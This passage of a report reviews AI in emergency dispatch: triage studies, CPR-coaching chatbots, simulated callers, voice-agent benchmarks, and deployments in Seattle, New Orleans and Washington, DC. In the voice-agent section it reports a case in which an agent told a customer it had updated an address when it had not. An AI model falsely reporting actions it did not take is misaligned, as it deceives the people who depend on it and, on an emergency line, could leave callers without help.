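The test favoured ALLMTS because the guidelines' owner wrote the scenarios to match the guidelines, a circularity that Janiszewski and colleagues acknowledge. Vstorm is also the owner's development partner. On two older sets of written cases from other studies, the system's accuracy fell to 41% (43 cases) and 58% (37 cases). Clinical experts judged that these cases contained too little detail and that a nurse would have needed to ask another question.

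Real callers leave out details too, and ALLMTS cannot ask about them. It treats anything missing from the note as absent, so if nobody asked about chest pain, the case is triaged as if there were none. The nurse who wrote the note has therefore already done much of the triage by deciding what to ask. The researchers are developing a version that can mark an answer as unknown and then question the caller or refer the case to a nurse, but they have not yet published a test of it.

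The researchers ran GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting, although stronger models were already available when the paper appeared. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 by June 2026. A newer model might judge urgency better without a guideline, but it would still have to guess where this company draws the line between, for example, going to hospital now and seeing a doctor today.

### ChatCPR and the 12 recorded calls

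In cardiac arrest, the caller needs instructions more than a priority level, and early chatbots were unreliable at giving them. The review *Large Language Models in Cardiology* describes a test of Microsoft's Bing chatbot as a CPR coach. When the caller was unsure whether the patient was breathing, the chatbot failed to ask for the address in five of ten runs.

Newer models do much better on the basics of CPR. A 2026 study in JAMA Internal Medicine by Desai, Ayers and colleagues scored several chatbots on simulated emergencies, such as drowning toddlers and collapsed joggers. UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* reports the results by product name, without version numbers. One checklist included the basics, such as where to press and how fast. A fuller one included the steps that give the patient the best chance, such as letting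 the chest rise fully between compressions. On average, the chatbots covered 90% of the basics, from 79% for Gemini to 97% for Claude and Grok, and 70% of the fuller checklist.

The researchers then built ChatCPR, an open-source agent based on dispatchers' training materials, and corrected it until it scored 100% on the same simulations. Finally, they compared it with dispatchers on 12 real, publicly available 911 calls.

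| | Dispatchers | ChatCPR |
|---|---|---|
| Basic steps | 85% | 100% |
| Fuller list | 63% | 99% |

In Sensible Medicine's *ChatCPR*, Ayers describes a blind comparison of ChatCPR with dispatchers. Dispatchers fell furthest behind on checking whether the patient was responsive, explaining how deep and fast to press, and telling the caller to fetch a defibrillator. ChatCPR's only mistake was asking about responsiveness and breathing in the wrong order in one call.

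The study scored the wording of ChatCPR's instructions, and nobody followed them on a patient. In the King County mock calls, callers pressed far too lightly even when a former dispatcher read them the standard script. An instruction that earns a point on a checklist may therefore do little to improve compressions.

A dispatcher may also leave out a step for a good reason. Sending a lone caller to look for a defibrillator interrupts compressions, and every extra sentence takes time. The callers were responding to the dispatcher, so the recordings cannot show whether they would have misunderstood ChatCPR, argued with it or hung up.

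The dispatcher had given CPR instructions in all 12 calls, so the study left out arrests that dispatchers miss, such as those in which a caller mistakes gasping for normal breathing. Better instructions can shorten only the delay after the dispatcher recognises the arrest.

Twelve calls are also too few to rule out occasional serious failures. A system that left out a basic step in one call in ten would still have a 28% chance of handling 12 calls without that mistake. The researchers ask for trials in real conditions and present ChatCPR as support for dispatchers rather than a replacement.

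### Can a language model play the caller?

Developers can test such systems on simulated callers before the public uses them. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *DispatchMAS*, built a simulation in which one language model plays the caller and another plays the dispatcher. For each case, the software turns a patient's hospital record into a story with one of six types of caller, such as a relative, a bystander or someone who speaks little of the dispatcher's language. At each turn, the software assigns the conversation to one of 32 chief complaints and gives the dispatcher model the instructions for that complaint.

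Four physicians rated 100 of these conversations. They judged that the dispatcher model contacted the right services in 94% of cases, gave advice in 91% and told the caller when to call back in 97%. They were less satisfied with the number of questions, giving it a middling score in 37% of cases. The researchers also found cases where the model asked too many questions or settled on the wrong complaint too early, mistakes that human dispatchers also make.

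The physicians' questionnaire was only about the dispatcher, so these ratings are weak evidence of whether the callers were realistic. The evidence on the callers comes from software that classified the emotion in their words, labelling 31% of them fearful and 25% sad. The researchers had also adjusted the callers' language to match five real 911 transcripts.

The models playing the caller and the dispatcher also drew on the same medical reference material and the same five transcripts, so the simulated caller is likely to describe symptoms in terms that the dispatcher model recognises. A real caller may say "he's sort of breathing", give the wrong street or give an answer that doesn't fit the question.

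DispatchMAS works entirely in text, so it contains no crying, background noise or people talking at once. Its reported average response time of 1.8 seconds for life-threatening cases is an estimate based on the number of utterances, not a measurement. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation cannot reproduce the noise and distress of real calls, and suggest testing DispatchMAS next as a training tool with professional dispatchers. Simulated callers are better suited to training and to finding gaps in a script, because a service can generate hundreds of rare cases without risk to anyone, but passing a simulated test would not show that a system is safe for real callers.

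### Delay and interruptions

A voice agent must also recognise when the caller has finished speaking, stop when the caller interrupts and ignore sounds not meant for it. The closest evidence comes from customer service. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested three voice systems on 278 tasks, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. Simulated customers spoke with various accents over a poor line, with traffic or barking dogs in the background, and sometimes coughed, interrupted or spoke to someone else.

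| System | Mean delay in answering or stopping | Score for answering and giving way | Turns in which it cut in on the caller | Score for ignoring irrelevant sounds | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-realtime-1.5 | 0.90 seconds | 100% | 14% | 6% | 35% |
| Google, gemini-live-2.5-flash | 1.14 seconds | 69% | 21% | 54% | 26% |
| xAI, grok-voice-agent | 1.15 seconds | 83% | 84% | 57% | 38% |

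Each system had a weakness that would matter on an emergency line. OpenAI's system reacted to nearly everything, so it could mistake something the caller said to the patient for an answer. Google's often failed to respond, and xAI's interrupted the caller in most turns. Accents hardly affected Google's system but reduced xAI's success on shopping tasks from 48% to 30%.

The most common obstacle was identifying the customer, because the agents misheard names and email addresses even when customers spelled them out. An emergency agent that misheard a street name could send the ambulance to the wrong place. In one conversation, an agent told the customer that it had updated an address when it had not. The equivalent on an emergency line would be telling a caller that an ambulance is coming when nobody has sent one.

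Voice systems have improved quickly since then. Sierra, which created the test, reports in *tau voice benchmarking real time voice agents on real world tasks* that the best score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, when xAI released grok-voice-think-fast-1.0. The best text models score about 85%. The simulated customers were more patient than real ones and had perfect memories, so even the newer score is weak evidence of how well voice agents would handle people in an emergency.

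Voice agents also face a tradeoff between speed and accuracy. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, from May 2026, reports that OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 took 1.12 seconds to start speaking on its fastest setting and 2.33 seconds on a slower one that reasons more. It answered 71.8% of a set of spoken reasoning questions correctly on the fast setting and 96.6% on the slow one. Over ten exchanges, the slow setting would add about 12 seconds to a call. Newer products, including OpenAI's GPT-Live, try to avoid this tradeoff by having one model talk while a slower one reasons in the background, according to *one model talks another one thinks*.

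Background noise is most disruptive at the start of a call. *The Voice on the Line* (2026), a study of noise filters for phone agents, counted how often an agent stopped talking although the caller had said nothing new. Between 48% and 78% of these false interruptions, depending on the filter, happened during the greeting, which made up 11% of the agent's speech. On an emergency call, an agent that kept stopping during its greeting would take longer to ask for the address.

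An agent that stops talking at the right moment must also respond correctly to what the caller said. *IHBench* (2026) gives the example of a customer who interrupts to say that an address was for work, not home. The agent has to recognise the correction, replace the earlier address, avoid repeating what the customer has already heard and continue from the right step. An agent would have to do the same for an emergency caller who realises that she has given her old address.

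*Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026), a November study that includes GPT-Live, tested how voice agents handle interruptions by playing a real question, a murmur such as "ajá" or nothing while the agent was speaking. The agent should stop only for the question. The silent condition shows how often it would have stopped anyway, which researchers need to know before they attribute a stop to the murmur. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) improved testing in a different way, by using recordings of real people who hesitate and stumble, instead of synthetic speech, to test six systems.

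### Callers who mislead or cannot speak

Some callers cannot say what is wrong. A woman whose attacker is in the room may tell the dispatcher that she called by accident, and her tone of voice may be the only sign that she needs help.

In June 2026, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou tested four voice systems as 911 dispatchers returning a dropped call (*Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*). The systems were Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni Plus and Qwen3.5 Omni Flash, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2. The simulated caller said that everything was fine, either calmly or while crying. The researchers expected the agent to send someone to check on the crying caller, in line with an American standard for handling 911 calls.

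All four systems ended the call with the crying caller in all five runs, as they did with the calm one. The researchers then told the systems to pay attention to how the caller sounded, and in some runs also told them not to end the call based on the caller's words alone if the voice suggested distress. The systems mentioned the distress more often but still ended the call in 39 of 40 runs.

Three of the four systems reliably identified the crying when the researchers played a clip and asked whether the speaker sounded distressed, so the problem was mostly not a failure to detect it. The fourth, Qwen3.5 Omni Flash, also described the calm speaker as distressed in 15 of 20 runs. A transcript of the callback would look like an ordinary accidental call, so a supervisor who read only transcripts would not notice the mistake.

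The test used synthetic voices and only five runs per condition. Its instructions described the task as a "short, routine callback", which may have encouraged the systems to finish quickly, and the systems had no written procedure for crying callers. Neither GPT-Live nor human dispatchers took the test. But 20 failures out of 20 are hard to attribute to chance, and adding an explicit instruction barely helped.

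Systems that first turn speech into text, such as the Copenhagen cardiac arrest model, cannot use the caller's tone because the transcript discards it. ALLMTS cannot either, because it receives only what a nurse wrote down. Such systems could still follow a rule that certain calls always go to a person, whatever the caller says.

Silent callers are even harder to handle. A silent call may be accidental, or the caller may have had a stroke, be choking or be hiding from an intruder. None of these tests measured whether an agent could tell such cases apart. *The Voice on the Line* includes four calls in which the caller says nothing for the first 6 to 24 seconds, but uses them to measure how well filters suppress background music.

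## What has happened where automated triage is in use?

Services that use AI on live emergency calls have published very little about what happened to the callers. In Seattle, transfers to a nurse line rose 32% after a machine-learning system began prompting dispatchers to make them, but nobody has shown whether the extra callers could safely do without an ambulance. In New Orleans, a voice agent answers some calls made near a known car crash, and the emergency agency estimates this saves its staff two hours a day. The strongest evidence about sending callers to nurses comes from a randomised trial in Washington, DC, that did not test AI.

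### Seattle's prompts

In 2019 the Seattle Fire Department signed an agreement that gave Corti, the company behind the Copenhagen cardiac arrest model, access to 911 calls to train its software. Around that time the department rebuilt its call-taking process on a custom Corti system. At first it used the AI only to check finished calls. Staff can review only a small percentage of medical calls by hand, while the software can check many more to see whether dispatchers asked the right questions.

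In December 2023 the department started using the AI during calls. The software analyses every medical 911 call and shows the dispatcher a message when it rates one as suitable for the nurse line. The dispatcher decides whether to transfer the caller, and the department does not penalise anyone for ignoring the message. The public learned of this in June 2026 from Beekman's *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (2026), an investigation in The Seattle Times.

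American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor, runs the nurse line from Texas. The department began transferring callers to it in 2022 to keep ambulances free for more serious cases. The nurses can give advice, arrange an online consultation, send a car to take the caller to a clinic, or order an ambulance.

The Copenhagen alert prompted dispatchers to send more help, while the Seattle prompt recommends a nurse line instead of an ambulance. If a dispatcher follows a wrong recommendation, someone who needs an ambulance goes without one, at least until a nurse notices. The most important measure of such a system is therefore how often it recommends the nurse line for urgent patients, but neither the department nor Corti has published that figure. The research on Corti's cardiac arrest model cannot provide it, because detecting an arrest is a different task from identifying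 callers who can wait.

### More transfers, but not more consistent ones

In a 2024 news release from Corti, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the company's technology with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. The department told The Seattle Times in May 2026 that the increase was 32%. Beekman doesn't give the number of transfers or the periods compared. There was no control group, so some of the rise may have had other causes.

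Some dispatchers used the nurse line much more than others, and Sayre had hoped that the prompts would make them more consistent. He said at a symposium in 2025 that this had not happened. He still considered the system validated and wanted to use it on more serious calls next.

If the prompts had worked as Sayre hoped, dispatchers who rarely used the nurse line would have moved closer to those who used it often. Transfers could have risen without that change if all dispatchers made more of them, or if those who already used the line most used it even more. Either way, transfers rose without evidence that dispatchers were sorting calls better.

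The 32% increase also does not show whether the extra transfers were correct. Suppose dispatchers used to transfer 100 callers a week and now transfer 132. If the 32 extra callers have sore throats and sprained wrists, the city has freed ambulances for people who need them more. But if one of them has early sepsis, the city may have avoided a few unnecessary journeys while dangerously delaying that person's care. To find out, researchers would need to follow the callers and record who later needed an ambulance, went to hospital or died.

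The department and the company defend the system mainly by saying that people remain in control. Chris Lombard, an assistant fire chief, told The Seattle Times that the dispatcher has the final say, and Corti said its software supports trained dispatchers, who follow the department's own protocols. Both also describe limits on the data. Corti says it does not own the Seattle calls and may not use them to train models for other customers.

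Beekman's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* covers a later city council hearing where the fire chief, Harold Scoggins, argued for the nurse line itself. He said the department has a limited number of vehicles and needed a way to reserve them.

Dispatchers' final say is a safeguard, but the prompts can still influence their decisions. The Swedish dispatchers who chose between waiting patients were also free to ignore the model, but seeing its mark changed many of their choices. Corti advertised the prompts as the reason for the rise in transfers. Emily Brice, who co-directs a health law charity in the region, warned that dispatchers could become less independent if the department gave them a reason to agree with the software.

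The department spends about $260,000 a year on Corti but could not give The Seattle Times a detailed account of the cost. In May 2026 it had no figures on whether the AI had improved outcomes for callers. At the council hearing, officials said the University of Washington was evaluating the system, but they did not immediately share details.

### Pamela Hogan and the wait for a nurse-ordered ambulance

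AMR generally faces penalties if its ambulances don't reach patients within set times. When the nurse line opened in 2022, the fire department changed the contract to exempt ambulances that nurses order, and the city stopped tracking how long those callers wait.

That year Pamela Hogan, a 71-year-old retiree, called 911 and the dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line. She waited more than ten hours for an ambulance and called 911 several more times. According to her estate's lawsuit against the city and AMR, she died without receiving care. AMR settled the suit in the summer of 2026.

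The live prompts began in December 2023, so they cannot have contributed to Hogan's death. However, the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, describes the use of Corti's software since December 2023 as contributing to delayed responses and at least one wrongful death lawsuit. A count of AI-related deaths based on such entries would wrongly include Hogan's.

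Hogan's case instead shows a weakness in the nurse line, and the prompts may now expose more people to it. If a dispatcher transfers a caller by mistake, the caller depends on the nurse to order an ambulance, and that ambulance has no deadline. Scoggins told the council that these calls are "now out of our system" and that AMR is responsible for tracking them. Bob Kettle, who chairs the public safety committee, replied that the city therefore cannot know whether Hogan's wait was unusual.

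Some other cities with nurse lines track these waits and set time standards for them. Kettle wants Seattle to track them and consider standards, but AMR signed a new five-year contract in 2025 and would have to agree to any change before the contract ends.

### The Washington, DC, trial

Wilson, Johnson and colleagues (2024) tested a nurse line in Washington, DC, in *A randomized controlled trial evaluating the effects of nurse-led triage*. The city estimated that about one in four of its medical 911 calls did not need an emergency service, according to The Lab @ DC's *Can nurses at the 911 call center improve care?*. The city placed nurses in the 911 centre, where they could arrange transport to a clinic.

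The Lab @ DC, the city's research team, built the experiment into the dispatch computer. The dispatcher first assessed the call as usual. If the caller qualified for the nurse line, the computer randomly offered the dispatcher either the normal emergency response alone or the option of a nurse as well. The trial included 6,053 callers from April 2018 to March 2019.

| Outcome | Normal response | Nurse option offered |
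|---|---|---|
| Ambulance dispatched | 97% | 56% |
| Ambulance took the patient somewhere | 73% | 45% |
| Emergency department visit within 24 hours (Medicaid patients) | 29.5% | 25.1% |
| Primary care visit within 24 hours (Medicaid patients) | 2.5% | 8.2% |

Medicaid is the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The ambulance figures come from Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy, where one of the researchers works. The figures for hospital and primary care visits come from *Nurse triage in 911 call centers drops ambulance dispatches by 41%* in Becker's Hospital Review.

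Random assignment makes these results much stronger than Seattle's before-and-after comparison. The nurse option clearly reduced ambulance use. In relative terms, ambulance journeys fell by 38% but emergency department visits by only 15%, which suggests that some callers who got no ambulance reached a hospital another way. The comparison is rough because the hospital figures cover only Medicaid patients. They may also miss some visits, since 29.5% looks low for a group in which ambulances transported almost three-quarters of callers.

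The researchers concluded that nurses can safely connect such callers to more suitable care in the short term, and the McCourt School of Public Policy describes the long-term effects as unclear. The computer offered the nurse option for roughly 3,000 callers, and a trial of this size could easily miss a rare harm. If one in 1,000 of these callers came to serious harm, the researchers would expect about three cases and would have a 5% chance of seeing none. At that rate, a city that diverted 20,000 callers a year would seriously harm about 20 of them.

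The programme has since handled nearly 75,000 calls and directed about 35,000 of the callers to other care, according to Becker's Hospital Review. That is 47%, close to the 44% of callers in the trial's nurse group who got no ambulance.

More than half of the callers in the nurse group still got an ambulance, either because the dispatcher did not use the nurse option or because the nurse sent the call back. A nurse line is therefore partly a second round of triage. How long callers wait for an ambulance after the nurse's decision matters a great deal, but Seattle does not track it.

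The Washington trial's result also does not apply directly to Seattle because the trial tested nurses who worked inside the 911 centre and dispatchers who chose callers without a model's prompt. If the Seattle software mainly reminds dispatchers of callers who already qualify under the protocol, its effect could resemble the trial's. If it leads them to transfer callers who would not have qualified, the trial provides little evidence about those callers' safety.

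### The New Orleans crash agent

The Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD) runs New Orleans's 911 line and its non-emergency 311 line. It adopted its voice agent because of the volume of calls about rush-hour crashes. A single crash could bring in hundreds of calls, said the chief technology officer of Carbyne, which built the agent, in GovTech's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*. Someone calling about a heart attack had to wait behind those calls, because call-takers cannot tell what a call is about before they answer it.

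OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026) describes how the agent has worked since autumn 2023. The agent answers only if all operators are busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash already reported and known to responders. It tells callers they have reached New Orleans 911 and asks whether they are calling about the accident at that location. Any answer except "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a human operator.

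If the caller says yes, the agent explains that 911 knows about the crash. It asks callers who were involved or have more information to stay on the line and tells the others they may hang up. The centre keeps the recording and call details in case detectives need them. OPCD says its compliance team has audited the tool heavily.

The design limits the harm a mistake can do. The agent only has to recognise one word, not judge how urgent a call is or recognise symptoms. If it hears silence, noise or an answer it cannot understand, the call goes to a person.

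Some risks remain. A driver who has just hit the queue of cars behind the first crash might say yes when the agent asks about the accident, hear that help is on its way and hang up, although nobody knows about the second collision. Somebody with chest pain in a flat above the junction would have to answer the question about the accident first. Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* says that callers with other emergencies go immediately back to a human dispatcher, but OPCD says that they return to the queue, where they will often have to wait because the agent works only when every operator is busy. OPCD does not say whether they keep their place.

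### The Bourbon Street attack

On 1 January 2025, a man drove a pickup truck into a New Year's crowd on Bourbon Street and killed 14 people. The voice agent answered the first two 911 calls before passing them to a person. For about 20 seconds, the centre classified the attack as a hit-and-run crash. GovTech attributes this account to Karl Fasold, OPCD's executive director.

The account is hard to reconcile with the conditions OPCD has published. The agent is supposed to answer only after someone has reported a crash and responders know about it, so it should not have answered the first calls about a new event. An unrelated crash may have been on record nearby, or someone may have reported the attack by another route. The rules may also have been looser at the time. The GovTech article describes the agent as answering every 911 call within 200 metres of a live crash and does not mention the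 condition that all operators must be busy.

The 20 seconds probably made little difference, since a hit-and-run also brings police and an ambulance. A human dispatcher might have made the same first guess if a caller said that a truck had hit people and driven on. But a person would have heard any screaming behind the caller, whereas the agent was checking for a yes. The incident shows that a tool built for duplicate reports can receive calls about an event that only looks like a duplicate.

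### How an inaccurate headline spread

In August 2026 many Americans read that New Orleans was replacing its dispatchers. The source was a Shreveport Times article by Tyler (2026), *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls*, whose full headline added "instead of a human". The article did explain that the agent asks about one incident and transfers other callers to a person. But it described a tool in its third year as a test, and it said that AI had been answering the city's 311 calls since April, although OPCD was still developing the 311 agent.

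The New York Post, Fox and Newsweek ran similar stories, according to Axios, and worried residents called council members and the mayor's office. Fasold, in *OPCD responds to article on use of AI*, said the reporter had not contacted the agency. The newspaper changed the article on 10 August. The new version, the Shreveport Times' *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (2026), says the AI handles some emergency calls, mainly about car accidents.

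The AI incident database that blurred the Hogan case also has an entry on New Orleans, OECD's *New Orleans Used AI to Answer 911 Calls Without Public Disclosure* (2026). This title is wrong too, because OPCD announced the tool before launch in a press release, *Orleans Parish Communication District to be the First to Implement Carbyne's New* (2023), and demonstrated it at a national conference. The entry's summary makes a narrower and better-founded complaint, that the city did not inform callers.

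### Voice agents on non-emergency lines

Most voice agents in American emergency centres answer non-emergency or administrative lines, which people use for things like noise complaints. Jefferson County, Colorado, has used AI since December 2022, and its assistant handles up to 40% of the calls for service on the administrative line, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025).

More centres followed in 2026. Snohomish and Kitsap counties, both near Seattle, put AI agents on their non-emergency lines, and Snohomish also gives its dispatchers an AI assistant on emergency calls. GeekWire reports a similar system in Washington State's Tri-Cities area. Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) describes Westcomm Regional Dispatch's plans to introduce a multilingual agent in phases.

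Fasold told Axios that he would not hesitate to use AI for non-emergency calls, because a mistake there is "not a tragedy, it's an inconvenience", whereas a mistake on 911 could kill someone. That view is reasonable for New Orleans' 311 line, where about half the calls are requests for information, but it is less safe for a line that people call when they are unsure whether they have an emergency.

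People with real emergencies do call advice lines. Copenhagen's medical helpline received 1,436 calls about strokes in 2021, including those left out of the stroke study's main comparison. That is about one in every 400 calls, or four a day. Sandra Millard, the woman stuck in her chair, had also called an advice line rather than 999.

An American administrative line probably gets fewer medical emergencies than a medical helpline, but nobody has published the rate. For example, a line with 500 calls a day would receive about 456 emergencies a year at Copenhagen's stroke rate. An agent that recognised 95% of them and passed them to a person would miss about 23 a year.

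Recognising which callers to transfer is difficult. An agent can transfer any caller who mentions chest pain, but it has less information to act on if a woman asks which pharmacy is open because her husband has turned a funny colour. In a laboratory test where voice agents called back a crying woman who said that all was well, every system ended the call.

The New Orleans crash agent also has a safer default than an agent that handles a whole conversation, because it returns the caller to a person unless it detects one particular answer. An agent that takes noise complaints usually has to keep the call unless something suggests an emergency, so if it fails to understand the caller, the call can stay with the machine.

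Published accounts of these non-emergency agents describe no case in which one kept a real emergency from reaching a dispatcher. This is weak reassurance, because a centre would find such a case only by reviewing calls the agent had closed or by noticing that the same person had dialled 911 a few minutes later. If the caller gave up and drove to hospital, the centre might never find out.

### How many centres use AI

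The most recent figure for uptake comes from the December 2026 survey that Carey reported, in which 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI. SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) gives a higher figure for the same research, probably because "exploring" includes centres that have only begun to consider AI. APCO International, a professional association for emergency communications staff, ran the survey with RapidSOS, which sells technology to 911 centres.

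Neither number measures how many centres use AI on live emergency calls. The 42% combines centres that use AI every day with those still comparing products, and "AI" covers everything from transcribing recordings to answering the phone. The respondents were also individual professionals rather than centres, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to answer.

Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* describes a 2025 survey of 1,379 staff in which 42% of centres were not using AI but were interested in it. The other 42% figure describes a different group, so treating the two as the same measure would wrongly suggest that nothing had changed in a year.

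### Whether callers know

Neither Seattle nor New Orleans tells 911 callers that AI is involved. Seattle's fire department website did not mention it either, and the city never assessed the system under its surveillance ordinance, which requires a review of technologies that analyse people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice. New Orleans callers can probably tell, since the agent's voice is obviously not human, according to GovTech. OPCD does not plan to announce when its 311 agent goes live.

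One practical argument against a warning at the start of each emergency call is that it would take several seconds and the caller could not do anything with the information. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argues that people who call 911 have no alternative and so cannot avoid a system they object to, which gives the city more reason to examine it in public before using it.

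A city can inform the public without delaying any call, for example by publishing what the system does, what data it keeps and how often it is wrong. It can also record whether a prompt appeared during a call. Calo argues that people whom dispatchers wrongly divert from the emergency system have a right to know how it happened. If Hogan had called two years later, her family would have needed the record of prompts to find out whether the software had played a part.

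After The Seattle Times asked about public awareness, Lombard said the department would be open about its use of AI from now on. The department is putting its next project, AI note-taking for firefighters at medical emergencies, through the city's full review process. The mayor's office says it will develop a way to reassess AI systems the city has already approved.

### What the agencies have measured

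The available figures differ greatly in how much they can support.

| Figure | Who produced it | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulances dispatched for 56% of callers, down from 97%, Washington, DC | Wilson and colleagues | Callers assigned at random |
| 32% more transfers to the nurse line, Seattle | Fire department | Earlier transfers, dates not given |
| 50% more transfers to the nurse line, Seattle | Corti | Earlier transfers, dates not given |
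| Two hours of call-takers' time saved a day, New Orleans | OPCD's director, as an estimate | Not stated |
| More than 30% fewer redundant calls among those triaged, New Orleans | Carbyne | Not stated |
| Distressed callers answered up to 40 seconds sooner, New Orleans | Carbyne | Not stated |
| Up to 40% of calls for service on the administrative line, Jefferson County | CISA | No comparison |

The New Orleans figures are hard to reconcile. Carbyne's *How New Orleans 911 Achieved a 30% Reduction in Redundant Calls* reports that the agent handled more than 3,500 "events" in 90 days, or about 40 a day. It also estimates that the agent can deal with six of every 20 calls about a crash, saving up to 16 minutes, or just under three minutes a call. If an event is a single call and the agent spares staff 30% of them, the saving is about half an hour a day. If an event is a crash with 20 callers,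 the saving could exceed ten hours. OPCD's estimate of two hours falls between these, and neither organisation explains how it calculated its number. Carbyne's "up to 40 seconds quicker on average" is also unclear, because it could describe an average or the best case.

Saving time is a plausible benefit in a centre that Fasold estimates is 40% short of full staffing. But the value of that time depends on whether callers with other emergencies got through sooner, and OPCD has not published waiting times with and without the agent.

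No agency has published the figures needed to judge whether its system is safe. For Seattle, the missing figures include how many transferred callers later got an ambulance, how long they waited, and how many went to hospital or died within a few days. It would also help to know what share of prompts dispatchers follow and what share concern urgent patients. For New Orleans, the missing figures include how many callers said yes but turned out to need help, and how long the agent delayed people calling about something else. No agency has reported separate results for callers with limited English, whom a system trained mostly on fluent speech is most likely to fail.

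Collecting better evidence need not be expensive. The Washington and Copenhagen trials both added a random choice to the dispatchers' software. Seattle could hide the nurse-line prompt in half of the calls that trigger it and compare what happens to the two groups of callers.

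## How many missed emergencies are acceptable?

Researchers have not agreed on an acceptable miss rate for medical dispatch. Trauma surgeons have published a rate of under 5% for injured patients, but nobody has validated it, and it concerns a different decision. A service can instead work out how many unneeded responses it is willing to send to catch one more emergency. That number depends on the condition and falls when ambulances are scarce.

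### Where the 5% comes from

The American College of Surgeons verifies American hospitals as trauma centres, which treat severe injuries. In its 2006 manual, it accepted a rate below 5% for under-triage, in which ambulance crews take severely injured patients to an ordinary hospital. In return, it accepted a rate of 25% to 50% for over-triage, in which they take less seriously injured patients to a trauma centre. The 2014 edition kept the 5% limit, narrowed the over-triage range to 25% to 35%, and added a similar calculation for whether a hospital had called out its full trauma team.

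The manuals supported these numbers with phrases such as "it was generally agreed". Davis, Dirks and colleagues (2017) found no study that had tested the numbers in *Attempting to validate the overtriage/undertriage matrix at a Level I trauma center*. They cite an estimate from Pennsylvania that trauma centres would need five times their capacity to meet the 5% target. Few services consistently come close to that target. *Accuracy and influencing factors of the Field Triage Decision Scheme*, a Korean study, cites a review of 21 studies in which under-triage ranged from 1% to 71.9%.

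The college's current rules are less specific. The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022), revised in July 2025, requires trauma centres to review their over- and under-triage rates, but that requirement sets no limit. The college's *VRC 2022 Standards Q&As* tells hospitals to use the 2022 edition on its own, so they cannot take the 5% from the older one. The college released another edition in October 2026, which takes effect in October 2027, according to the book's web page. Researchers still quote the old percentages. *A Systematic Literature Review of Trauma Systems* gives 5% and up to 50% as the benchmark, while Nilsbakken and colleagues give 5% and 25% to 35%.

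Medical dispatch has no equivalent of the trauma figures. Dami and colleagues report that 31 experts met in 2004 and set standards for ambulance research but reached no agreement on over- and under-triage. They called their own centre's 78% over-triage unacceptable but could not say what rate would be acceptable. Bohm and Kurland still found no consensus in 2018 and argued that services must first agree on how to report errors. In 2025, Nilsbakken and colleagues compared Oslo's dispatchers with the trauma figures but warned that those figures mainly concern hospital trauma teams.

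### Why the trauma figure does not fit dispatch

Many dispatch centres would easily meet the 5% limit, because the college's 2014 method divides missed cases by all patients who got the lesser response rather than by all severe cases. Vaud's rate, calculated the same way, is 4.6% and would pass, although its dispatchers ranked 14% of urgent patients too low.

The trauma method also judges the decision by an injury score that doctors can calculate only after examining the patient. Davis and colleagues tested the method at a trauma centre in Fresno, California, that in 99% of cases followed the college's criteria for calling out the team. The method counted 1,256 patients as under-triaged, of whom 57 (4.5%) died, and 848 as over-triaged, of whom 112 (13%) died. The patients who supposedly got too much help were about three times as likely to die. Most of the 112 who died were dead or dying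 on arrival, and doctors could not complete their examination, which probably explains their low injury scores.

Results differ when a miss is defined as a patient who met the college's criteria on arrival but did not get the full team. *Trauma team activation following motor vehicle accidents*, a German study, cites research in which 30% of these patients died, compared with 21% of those who met the criteria and got the full team. Staff could see these patients' danger when they made the decision, whereas in Fresno much of the danger became clear only later. The comparison is observational, and none of the German study's own under-triaged patients died, but it suggests that a useful miss rate should count emergencies that someone could have recognised at the time.

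Dami and colleagues would ideally count a low priority as under-triage only if it affected the patient's outcome, though they admit that this is often a subjective judgement. The Danish reviewers made that judgement when they looked for preventable deaths among low-priority callers, and they found a rate of one potentially preventable death in 5,249 calls. A limit on such deaths would be closer to what the public cares about, but it would leave out pain, disability and patients whom the service could not trace.

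### The price of one more emergency caught

A decision rule can replace a fixed percentage of acceptable misses. Suppose a dispatcher can send a higher or a lower response, and *p* is the probability that the patient has a true emergency. C_over is the loss from an unneeded higher response, and C_under is the loss from a miss.

If the dispatcher sends the higher response, it turns out to be unneeded with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_over. If the dispatcher sends the lower one, the expected cost is *p* × C_under. The higher response is the better choice when

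*p* × C_under > (1 − *p*) × C_over

which rearranges to

*p* > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so a service can measure a miss in unneeded responses.

| A miss is as bad as | Send the higher response when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 unneeded response | 50% |
| 9 unneeded responses | 10% |
| 28 unneeded responses | 3.4% |
| 99 unneeded responses | 1% |

C_under covers only the harm that a faster response would have prevented. It is high for a choking patient and low for one with a broken wrist. It can also be low for a dying patient whom nobody could save. A single acceptable miss rate for all calls therefore makes little sense.

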